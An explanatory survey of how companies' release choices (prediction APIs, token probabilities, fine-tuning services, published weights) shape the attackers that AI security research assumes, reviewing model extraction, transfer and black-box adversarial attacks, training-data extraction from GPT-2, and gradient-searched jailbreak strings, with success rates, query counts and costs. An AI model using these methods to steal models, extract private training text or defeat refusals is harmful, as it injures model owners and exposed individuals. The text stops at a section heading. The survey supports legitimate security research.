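# How Companies' Release Decisions Shape the Attackers That Academic AI Security Studies

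## What attackers are assumed to know, and how a release changes it

AI security is the study of how people can make an AI system misbehave, extract information its owner meant to keep private, or use it in ways its developer forbids, and of how to prevent this. University researchers do much of this work on models that companies build, and the companies decide what outsiders can have: a chat window, a paid service for programmers, a file of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or nothing. A release decision determines what a company makes available about a model, to whom and for how long, including any later withdrawal. Because researchers can run attacks only on what they can access, release decisions may influence which attacks the literature describes and which defences researchers test.

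Every claim about an attack or a defence rests on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls these the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For example, a spammer might want to get one particular advertisement into an inbox, know that a filter exists and which of their earlier messages it blocked, and be able to reword the message but not alter the data that trained the filter. Without a threat model, nobody can refute a defence, because its designer can always reply that the successful attacker broke an unwritten rule.

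For image classifiers, researchers often put the capability in mathematical form. The attacker may replace an image x with an altered image x′ only if the distance D(x, x′) stays below a budget ε. Carlini and colleagues give one common measure of robustness as the average, over images, of the worst error the attacker can cause within that budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

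Here f is the model, y is the right answer and L is the size of the error. The expression has no term for the attacker's knowledge, but that knowledge determines how close an attacker can get to the maximum, which is usually too hard to compute exactly. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest, while one without them has to probe the model. A defence that survives a fully informed attacker should therefore survive an ignorant one too, but the reverse does not follow.

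### One model, three releases

Suppose a company first offers its language model through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model on the company's servers. An attacker using the API has black-box access, meaning they can send text and see the text that comes back, but can't see inside the model. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the privacy of training data, formalises this access as an oracle that accepts an input x and returns the model's answer. One version counts queries and returns nothing after N of them. The company can change what an attacker can learn by lowering N, returning only the top answer, or attaching a confidence to each possible answer.

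Suppose a company's API returns logprobs with each token (a word or piece of a word). These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates. The customer then has gray-box access, meaning outputs plus some inside information. The term covers attackers who know very different things. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, applies it both to someone who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters and to someone who has the parameters but not the training data. By that definition, a person who downloads Llama 4 or Qwen 3 is a gray-box attacker, because Meta and Alibaba published those models' weights but not their training data. Most researchers would call the same person a white-box attacker, the usual term for someone who has the weights and can compute gradients.

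Next, the company opens fine-tuning to customers, who upload example conversations. The company's servers train a private copy of the model on them, and each customer can query their own copy but never receives the weights. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's version of this service for GPT-4. OpenAI's filter rejected their openly harmful training sets but accepted a set of 100 harmless examples. When the prompt supplied the opening of the answer, the model gave fully harmful answers to 0.8% of a set of harmful requests before training on those examples and 71.2% after.

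Finally the company publishes the weights. Anyone can now compute gradients, read the model's internal activity and retrain it, with no filter on the training data and no account for the company to suspend. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list the techniques that each level of access permits. Applied to the imagined company, and with the fine-tuning service added, the list looks like this:

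| What the company offers | What a user sees | What a user can change | Methods this adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text service | Outputs | The input | Hand-written attacks, trial-and-error search, attacks prepared on other models |
| Text with token probabilities | Outputs and some probabilities | The input | Search guided by the probabilities |
| Fine-tuning service | Outputs of a private copy | The input and, through training examples, the copy's behaviour | Training that weakens refusals |
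| Published weights | Everything inside the model | Anything, on the user's own copy | Gradient-guided search, changes to internal activity, unrestricted retraining |

An attacker in one row may know more about a model than an attacker in another but have less control over it. A fine-tuning customer can change a model without seeing its weights, while a thief who copies a hosted model's weights can see the whole model but cannot alter the version that serves other people. NIST treats knowledge and capability as separate dimensions, so reading a model's parameters and controlling them count as different things. Casper and colleagues, who wrote before commercial fine-tuning was a standard subject for auditors, reserve fine-tuning for white-box access and for what they call "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor may run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Commercial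 services offer fine-tuning without the other powers that come with either kind of access.

A company can also reveal more than it intends. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early survey of machine-learning security, noted that firms compress models and ship them on smartphones, where a determined phone owner may recover the internals by reverse engineering. Salem and colleagues also describe model stealing, in which an attacker rebuilds a model from its answers and then has white-box access to the copy.

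### Three meanings of "realistic"

Authors often defend a threat model by calling it realistic or practical, and they mean at least three things by it.

One justification for an assumed attacker is that it matches the access companies currently provide. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), which measures how much training text an attacker can extract through an API, calls its setting "general and realistic" because commercial services return probabilities for a limited number of top tokens, typically at most 20. *Position* (2026), which argues that companies should let customers steer models with numerical vectors as well as words, assumes an attacker who can send queries at a limited rate and see the outputs. It says this intentionally matches existing text services, and it excludes white-box attacks because they "fall outside the scope of current commercial and enterprise deployments".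 NIST similarly calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces built for ordinary customers.

Another assumption is that real attackers use the access a release provides, but the existence of an API does not establish this. Salem and colleagues write that threat models should ideally match the known or assumed capabilities of real-world adversaries. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often imagine someone who alters a road sign to fool a self-driving car, though such a person may have little financial motive. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that their models and data were often harder to reach than papers assume.

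The remaining meaning is that a prudent defender should assume attackers have the access, whoever has it now. This idea comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who was Dutch, held that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a principle Claude Shannon later shortened to "the enemy knows the system". Researchers applied it to machine learning well before companies sold access to language models. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a study of systems that flag unusual network traffic, cites the principle and also assumes that the attacker knows the exact trained model at every moment. It argues that an attacker who watches the same traffic can train nearly the same model.

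Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, acknowledge that their white-box attacks may not be practical against some systems. They assume the strongest adversary because a defence has to face the worst case. However, a footnote in the paper reports that later work defeated their defence with a more resource-intensive kind of attack, so assuming an attacker with full knowledge had not guaranteed a hard enough test. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence and in an honest effort to break it.

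Cryptographers keep a key secret, but it is less obvious what the equivalent is for a model. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep something secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise at each query meets both conditions. A fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A large model's weights are hard to replace because retraining is expensive, and model stealing may let an attacker work them out through queries. Defenders therefore have reason to plan for a leak of the weights, even when the company does not intend to publish them.

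Many papers combine these justifications. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of the detector, partly because many detectors' designs are public and partly because of Kerckhoffs's principle. Only the first reason depends on what developers choose to publish. A release changes what access exists immediately, and may later change what attackers use. It should not change what a prudent defender assumes, so a field that strictly followed Kerckhoffs's principle would have assumed white-box attackers throughout and treated each release as a better chance to experiment.

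### Surrogates and transfer

Even researchers who strictly follow Kerckhoffs's principle need a model to experiment on. When the target model is closed, they usually use a surrogate, which is a model the attacker controls and uses to prepare an attack on the target. The attack transfers if it also works on the target. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) already described an attacker who queries a classifier, trains a surrogate on the answers and uses it as a template. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that attacks can transfer between models with different architectures and different training data, provided the models do the same task.

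*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, distinguishes two ways to obtain a surrogate. An attacker can train one on their own data, but whether it resembles the target depends a good deal on luck. They can also send inputs to the target and train the surrogate to copy its answers, and more effort then produces a better copy and more transfer. The second method needs query access, so a company that opens an API also gives attackers the answers they need to train a surrogate this way.

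Language models follow the same pattern. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that whether a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, transferred to a second model depended on how strongly it worked on the first and how similarly the two models represented text internally. Training the first model on the second one's replies to harmless prompts made jailbreaks transfer more often. A company that watches only for harmful requests would not notice this training, because the prompts are harmless.

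Attacks still transfer only partly from one model to another. *JailBound* (2026) prepared jailbreaks on one open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and tried them without further tuning on models from other developers. They succeeded on average 21% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% against GPT-4.1 and 36% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, all closed models from 2025. Against two small open-weight models, from Meta and Google, the averages were 41% and 44%. A white-box result on an open model is therefore weak evidence about any particular closed one, but a one-in-five success rate is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. One company's decision to publish a model's weights can therefore change the attackers another company faces.

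### What would show that a release changed the research

If papers on a form of access become more common after a company offers it, that alone is weak evidence that the release caused the increase. Three kinds of evidence together would make a better case: the shift begins after the release and concerns the access it added, papers give the release as a reason, and work that depended on the access declines when the company withdraws it.

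*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) shows how the timing test could be done. Meta released the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers in February 2023. Habibi tracked weekly activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared about 6,400 people who had contributed to code for language-model papers with about 4,800 contributors to popular projects outside AI. The language-model group's activity dipped in the week of the release, then rose by an estimated 40% to 140%, depending on the method and period.

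Habibi acknowledges that the two groups were already diverging before the release and that there was no direct record of who used LLaMA. OpenAI also released GPT-4 in mid-March, and when Habibi ended the window the day before, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The study doesn't show which attackers researchers assumed, because it measures how much they did on GitHub. A study of threat models would need the same design, with papers sorted by the access they assume. It would also have to account for white-box papers that predate all of these releases and were justified by Kerckhoffs's principle.

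Stated reasons are more direct evidence, though authors often give several at once. Pelrine and colleagues say they chose GPT-4 partly because the recent release of its fine-tuning API "means it is understudied". They also say that GPT-4 was better at many tasks than any other widely available model, and that its fine-tuning service had a moderation filter worth testing. The first and third reasons concern the terms of access. The second points to a rival explanation, that researchers may have chosen the model for its new capabilities.

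Convenience and cost are harder to separate from a release, because much of what a release does is make a model cheap and easy to use. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, examined the use of large pretrained models across the sciences and found that 78% of those adopted since 2019 were open-weight. Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, and in every field researchers typically used models at least three years old. Trišović and colleagues suggest the cost and technical demands of larger systems as a plausible reason. If security researchers behaved the same way, a shift could trail a release by years and the timing test would miss it. But they can move much faster, as Pelrine and colleagues did with features that OpenAI had just added.

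Reviewers' expectations could also push work towards open models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends that reviewers require a justification for conclusions that rest on closed models and treat its absence as valid grounds for rejection. This recommendation doesn't show what reviewers actually do. Where they follow it, researchers will probably move to open-weight models gradually and stay with them whatever happens to a company's API.

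The most informative case would be a company changing access to a model without changing the model or its price, for instance by removing token probabilities from an existing API. A drop in work that needs probabilities would then be hard to attribute to anything else. The absence of a drop would be harder to interpret, because researchers can switch to a competitor's service or continue with a surrogate. This test is not possible for published weights. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that a developer cannot take back a model that other people have already downloaded.

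## Paid prediction services and black-box attacks, 2016 to 2018

Between 2013 and 2015, most researchers who attacked image classifiers had full access to the models. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that an optimisation procedure could find an almost invisible change that made a network misread an image. The procedure succeeded on every sample tried, on networks ranging from small ones that read handwritten digits to AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs. Many of these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, also fooled other models, a finding that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) highlighted.

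This suggested that an attacker might not need the target's weights. But Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that every existing attack of this kind required either the model's internals or its training data.

The idea of a black-box attacker predates paid prediction services. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed how to recover a linear classifier, such as a simple spam filter, from its yes-or-no answers. Researchers lacked commercial systems to try such attacks on until prediction services provided several.

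### Companies start selling predictions

By February 2016 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a smaller firm called BigML all offered machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded a dataset, the company trained a model on it, and programs could then send new inputs and receive predictions. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, compared these four with PredictionIO, an open-source alternative:

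| Service | Owner can download the model | Owner can charge others for predictions | Predictions come with confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes |
| BigML | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PredictionIO | Yes | No | No |

On Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's prediction services, even the customer whose data had trained a model could only query it. Tramèr and colleagues tested model stealing, which they called model extraction, against such services. An attacker might steal a model to get predictions without paying, to learn about the training data, or to practise evading a fraud detector on a private copy.

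Earlier theory had mostly assumed that each query returns only a label. The services returned confidence scores with many decimal places, and several also accepted inputs with some features missing. Tramèr and colleagues used both of these details in their strongest attacks, so the way companies released the services shaped the method. They also gave these details as their reason for studying a new setting.

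### Three queries recover a two-feature model

Logistic regression, which all five services supported, shows how much a confidence score gives away. The model multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p. Rearranging the formula gives the log-odds, which is a plain linear expression:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b$$

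Each probability the service returns is therefore one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with two features has three unknowns, and three queries are enough:

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2 | w₂ = −2 |

The attacker now has w = (1, −2) and b = 0 and can compute the model's prediction for any other input without paying. For the input (1, 1), the log-odds are −1, so the service would return about 0.269. Extracting such a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, regardless of how much data its owner used to train it.

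On the two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues tested on their own machines, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per thousand predictions, even 113 queries would cost less than ten cents. The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. Small neural networks were harder to copy because their equations have no direct solution, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit. With 5,410 queries on average, the copies of these networks matched the originals more than 99.9% of the time.

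A decision tree sorts an input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint, so there is no such equation to solve. But each endpoint often has a unique confidence score, which identifies the route the input took. An attacker can reconstruct the questions by changing one feature at a time and watching the score. Incomplete inputs reduce the number of queries needed, from 1,722 to 1,150 for a tree that rated credit applicants.

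Tramèr and colleagues then attacked two live services, with these results:

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records, to predict income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | A survey on how people like steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

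Each of the four copies matched its original on every tested input, and the two Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. However, the researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts on public data. The experiments show that the interfaces leaked enough to copy a model of this kind, but not that anyone had exposed a valuable model in this way or had tried to steal one.

An attacker can also use a copy of a model to carry out a second attack. An earlier method reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, and it worked best when the attacker had the model's parameters. Without a copy, recovering every face from a model trained on 40 people would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy and then recovered all 40 faces from it.

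### When the service returns only a label

The obvious defense is to return only the yes-or-no answer, without a score. In the two-feature example, the attacker would then learn that (1, 0) is a yes and (0, 1) is a no. The point (0, 0) is exactly on the border, so it could be either. The attacker could not work out the weights from these answers, because infinitely many pairs fit them.

The attacker can still search for the border. Suppose they hold the second feature at 1 and vary the first between 0 and 5. The label flips at 2, and since each query can halve the range that contains the flip, ten queries locate it to within 0.005. A similar search with the second feature at −1 finds a flip near −2. These two points determine the border, x₁ = 2x₂, but finding them takes more than twenty queries instead of three. The attacker also can't tell from labels how confident the model is on either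 side of the border. A model with weights (10, −20) gives the same label as the original on every input, but for (1, 0) its probability is above 0.9999, while the original's is 0.731.

Copying a model took far more queries without scores. Lowd and Meek's border-searching method needed about 2,050 queries on average for the models that had taken 41 with scores. Another method, which repeatedly retrains a copy and queries the inputs where the copy is least certain, needed 827 to reach over 99% agreement with the original. For models with more than two classes, the average rose from 260 queries to 26,000. Neural networks took 108,200 queries to reach about 99% agreement, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a thief would save any money at that point.

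Rounding the scores gave much less protection than withholding them. If the service in the example rounded to two decimal places, the attacker would compute weights of about 0.995 and −1.992, close to the correct values. In the experiments on multiclass logistic regression, rounding to four or five places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still far outperformed any attack that used only labels. A company that wanted real protection would have had to withhold scores from honest customers too. Companies faced the same choice years later over token probabilities from language models.

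### BigML's reply

In September 2016, after the magazine *Wired* covered the work, Cetinsoy (2016) responded on BigML's blog with *Hype or Reality?*, arguing that the research posed no threat to the company's platform. Cetinsoy wrote that owners could already download their own models, that no BigML customer was charging others for predictions, and that the only black-box models on offer had been the researchers' own. If a customer wanted to sell predictions from a secret model, they could charge enough that copying it wouldn't be worth the money, and BigML could detect and slow down the systematic queries needed to copy a complex model.

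Cetinsoy also compared extraction to software piracy, which society deals with mainly through the courts. Cetinsoy argued that even if copying were easy, there would still be "an important disincentive" because copying violates intellectual property law, but conceded knowing of no major lawsuit over a copied model.

The legal claim was weaker than it sounded. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), which examined how US law might treat such attacks, quoted it and pointed out that copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does. An extracted model reproduces the behaviour without the code, so it probably would not infringe. Trade-secret law might help an owner who had taken reasonable precautions. Terms of service could forbid extraction, but they bind only the people who agreed to them, so they might not stop others from using a copy that a customer had posted publicly.

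The argument about customers was stronger. The attack was realistic in that it matched the access BigML provided, but less so in another sense, because BigML knew of nobody using that access in a way that gave a thief something to take. Slides on model extraction from Aalto University (2019) still raised the questions of whether such attacks were realistic and whether a service could detect them. Later surveys of practitioners also address how realistic the attacks are.

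### A rough copy is enough to mislead the original

Papernot and colleagues wanted to fool a hosted model, and a poor copy of it was enough for that. Their attacker has the service label a small set of images and trains a surrogate model on the answers. The attacker then finds which changes to those images would most affect the surrogate's output, makes those changes and has the service label the results. After a few rounds of retraining, the surrogate's decision boundaries roughly match the target's. The attacker then uses established white-box methods to create adversarial examples on the surrogate.

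The first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained a network automatically and returned only labels. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and the resulting classifier was 94.97% accurate. A surrogate that began with 150 other digits was only 81.20% accurate, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images altered to fool the surrogate. Starting instead with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad lowered the surrogate's accuracy to 67.00% but the attack's success rate only to 78.72%, so an attacker needed neither the training data nor an accurate surrogate.

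Models that Amazon and Google trained on the same digits misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively, of the images produced using surrogates built with 800 queries. The conditions were easy because each pixel could shift by up to 30% of the range from black to white and any wrong answer counted as a success. The task was also simple, and other researchers soon questioned whether the method would work on photographs.

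Amazon's service determined what Papernot and colleagues could attack, but they assumed an attacker with less information than it provided. The service returned probabilities, but their attacker used only labels. They argued that real attackers see labels more often than probabilities.

The surrogate also exposed a weakness in how researchers had been testing defences. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks harder to fool, had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. It flattened the gradients that those attacks follow but left the model's mistakes in place. A surrogate trained on the defended model's labels still had useful gradients, and examples made with it fooled the defended model, even though this attack required less knowledge of the model than the direct attacks that had failed. The original tests had given the attacker full access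 but had not used an adaptive attack, which would have worked around the flattened gradients.

The surrogate attack then became a standard test. According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers used it to show that their defences held up in a black-box setting. That paper's own attack, which assumed gray-box access, succeeded 2 to 3.4 times as often against three versions of one defence, so passing the standard test was weak evidence that a defence would resist other attacks.

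### Scores, labels and the products behind them

Surrogates were unreliable when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) prepared images using several local models and sent them to Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition. Most of the images meant to cause an error of any kind succeeded. Of the images prepared using a group of models to get a chosen label, Clarifai gave 18% a label close to the chosen one.

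Researchers therefore looked for ways to attack the target directly, and the methods they could use depended on what it returned. *ZOO* (Chen et al., 2017) is a score-based attack, meaning that it relies on the target's confidence scores. If a slight change to one pixel raises the score of the wrong class, the attacker has learned part of the gradient without seeing the model. Estimating the whole gradient this way takes two queries for every colour value of every pixel, or 536,406 queries for an image of 299 by 299 pixels, so *ZOO* introduced shortcuts that work on a few values at a time.

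*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced an attack that uses only the model's final answer, not its scores. The attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only those that leave the answer wrong. On ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier, it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image to finish, although far fewer produced a change that people could barely see. One gradient-based attack on the same model needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations.

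Brendel and colleagues justified this label-only attack by saying that deployed systems such as self-driving cars and voice assistants rarely reveal scores. They demonstrated it on Clarifai's commercial models for recognising brands and celebrities. Those models did return scores, but the attack ignored them. A year earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had found that every cloud service they examined returned scores. The two groups had different products in mind. Companies that sold predictions to programmers tended to include scores, while finished products showed users only the result.

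Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, made the link to products explicit. They defined three settings, gave a commercial example of each, and measured how often an attacker could force a chosen wrong label:

| Setting | Product given as the example | What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
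| Limited queries | Clarifai's detector of explicit images | All probabilities, at a price per query | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial information | Google Cloud Vision | Scores for the top labels only | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label only | Google Photos | A ranked list of labels | 90% | 2.7 million |

Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack in the first setting would cost under $30 per image, and the median label-only attack would cost about $6,500. A company that hides its scores can make the attack too expensive for many attackers, though it remains possible.

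Ilyas and colleagues collected these figures from a public image classifier, Inception-v3, rather than from the products in the table. They restricted their own access to the classifier to imitate each product. Their attack on Google Cloud Vision itself was a single demonstration, in which the service labelled a picture of skiers as a dog. That attack allowed pixel changes twice as large as those allowed in the main experiments.

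Once researchers could imitate an API with a downloaded model, they no longer depended on the companies. By 2018 Google had merged its Prediction API, one of Papernot and colleagues' targets, into another product, but black-box research continued. *Back in Black* (2021) sorted 20 recent papers into score-based, decision-based, transfer and "non-traditional" attacks, and *ADBA* (2024) tested a new label-only attack on six standard image models. The withdrawal test from the previous section is therefore of little use here, because researchers could continue their experiments after a service closed.

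### Combinations of access that nobody studied

If researchers had followed commercial interfaces closely, the most common interfaces should have attracted the most attacks. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, provide a way to check. They collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker receives from the target and what data the attacker already has. They presented the results in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, and as a poster at NDSS, a security conference. In the grid below, "enough" data means enough to train a useful model, and a dash marks a combination for which they found no attack:

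| Attacker's own data | No queries | Labels only | Top scores only | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the target's, or none; not enough | Studied | Studied | One attack | Studied |
| Unlike the target's; enough | – | – | – | – |
| Partly like the target's; not enough | Studied | – | – | Studied |
| Partly like the target's; enough | – | – | – | – |
| Like the target's; not enough | Studied | Studied | – | Studied |
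| Like the target's; enough | Studied | Studied | – | Studied |

Half of the 24 combinations are empty. The column for services that return scores for only the top few labels is the emptiest, with a single attack, which Ilyas and colleagues built with Google Cloud Vision in mind. Yet Suya and colleagues consider this kind of service the most likely situation for an attack on a deployed classifier. Clarifai's models, for instance, returned scores for at most 200 classes. Most other researchers had assumed that attackers see either every score or none, probably more because those cases are the easiest to define than because of what any company sold.

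Suya and colleagues adapted a leading score-based attack to a service that returns only the top label and its score. Their version clearly beat Ilyas and colleagues' attack, but an existing label-only attack outperformed it most of the time. An attacker with the extra score should do at least as well as one without it, so the result shows how undeveloped the methods for this setting were. An empty cell in the grid is no evidence that a service is safe, because a label-only attack works just as well on a service that returns scores.

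The two completely empty rows describe an attacker who has many images, but none from the same source as the target's training data. Suya and colleagues call this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can download millions of images, while a company's training set is usually private. Academic experiments more often gave the attacker data like the target's, or a ready-made model trained on such data. This was easy to do because the attacker and the target could use the same public dataset.

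Unstated differences in access also distorted comparisons between attacks. In an example from the NDSS poster by Suya and colleagues, an attack called ODS-RGF appeared to beat the older Square Attack, needing an average of 1,242 queries instead of 2,317. But Square Attack had no surrogate. When the researchers gave it one, it needed 117 queries and succeeded every time, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time.

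## GPT-2, Llama and research that needs a model's weights

Researchers who studied large language models had less choice than those who attacked image classifiers, who could download a standard model and limit their own access to imitate a commercial service. Most universities could not afford to train a large language model, so researchers relied on what developers released, and the developers changed their release policies several times.

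In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a passage of text. At first the company published only the smallest of four versions, citing the risk that people would use the largest to produce deceptive text. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and from June 2020 offered access only through an API.

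Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone posted them online about a week later, and other developers soon turned them into chat models, including Vicuna and Guanaco. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, including chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests, under a licence that let almost anyone use it. OpenAI resumed publishing language-model weights in August 2025 with GPT-OSS. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese.

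### Finding training text inside GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-2 had memorised particular documents. Many people at the time assumed that large language models did not, because the models predicted new text about as well as their training text. The researchers called GPT-2 "nearly a perfect target". OpenAI had collected the model's training text from public web pages, so any personal details they extracted were already online. But OpenAI had not published the dataset itself, so the researchers could not accidentally design their attack around its contents.

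The researchers assumed an attacker who sees GPT-2's outputs and can compute the probability of any passage, but cannot inspect the weights. They called this black-box access, although the probabilities make it gray-box under a stricter definition. They defended it as realistic because GPT-3 and other models were available through APIs. The published weights still helped them, because they could generate 600,000 passages without a company's query limits or fees and compare the full model with two of the smaller versions.

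Their next task was to pick out the memorised passages. One clue is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a passage of n tokens:

$$\mathcal{P}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of one in a hundred. Memorised text has low perplexity, but so does "I love you" repeated many times. The researchers therefore looked for passages that GPT-2 predicted unusually well compared with a smaller GPT-2 or with zlib, a compression program. Zlib compresses a repeated phrase well but barely shrinks a random-looking web address, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts well and zlib compresses badly is more likely to come from the training data.

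The researchers generated text in three ways and ranked each set by six measures. They took 100 passages from each of the 18 rankings and searched the web for exact matches. They also sent all 1,800 to OpenAI, which checked them against the training data. About a third of the passages, 604, were memorised, and in the best ranking the share was 67%. Of the 604, 46 named individuals in text other than news, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details. Some of the memorised text appeared in only one training document.

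The weights were enough to carry out the attack, but confirming the results required OpenAI's cooperation. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reduced this dependence by assembling its own large collection of text and searching it for matches with the output of 17 models that were open to varying degrees. It also extracted memorised training data from ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered only as a service.

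### From open chat models to closed products

The best-known attack of the Llama period required gradients, unlike extracting text from GPT-2. Until 2023, people wrote most successful jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to automate the work had achieved little. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a program that searches for a short, usually meaningless string that makes a model more likely to answer a harmful request when a user adds it to the request.

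There are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000, far too many to try. Gradients indicate which changes are most likely to help, so the program can ignore nearly all the others. The method extends AutoPrompt, a 2020 technique, so the idea predates LLaMA. But Vicuna and Guanaco, the chat models that guided the search, came out of LLaMA's release and leak. The researchers said they chose these models "largely for simplicity".

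These models were also easy to combine. As *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) explains, a search that adds up gradients from several models usually needs models that share a tokenizer. Models built on LLaMA inherited its tokenizer.

On the models that supplied the gradients, the method worked very well. One string prepared on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna succeeded on 98% of new requests to that model, and one prepared on the Llama 2 chat model of the same size succeeded on 84%. Zou and colleagues then tried strings prepared on Vicuna and Guanaco against closed models. The table shows the percentage of 388 harmful requests that each closed model answered:

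| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a string prepared on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| With a string prepared on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| With up to four strings in turn | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the row with the most lenient criterion, an attack counted as a success if any of the four strings worked, and PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each prompt. Even so, single strings often worked on models whose weights the researchers had never seen. This made a white-box method relevant to companies that sell only API access, because an attacker can compute the gradients on a downloaded model and then send the resulting string to the target as text.

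Unlike the surrogate attacks of 2016, this one required no queries to the target during preparation, so the target's operator had no chance to notice the search. Vicuna still resembled a surrogate, because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Zou and colleagues suggested this might explain why the strings worked better on OpenAI's models.

Anyone could obtain the access this attack needed, but real attackers may have had little reason to use gradients if they could write jailbreaks by hand. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that people still outperformed automated attacks on language models.

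### How reliably the strings transfer

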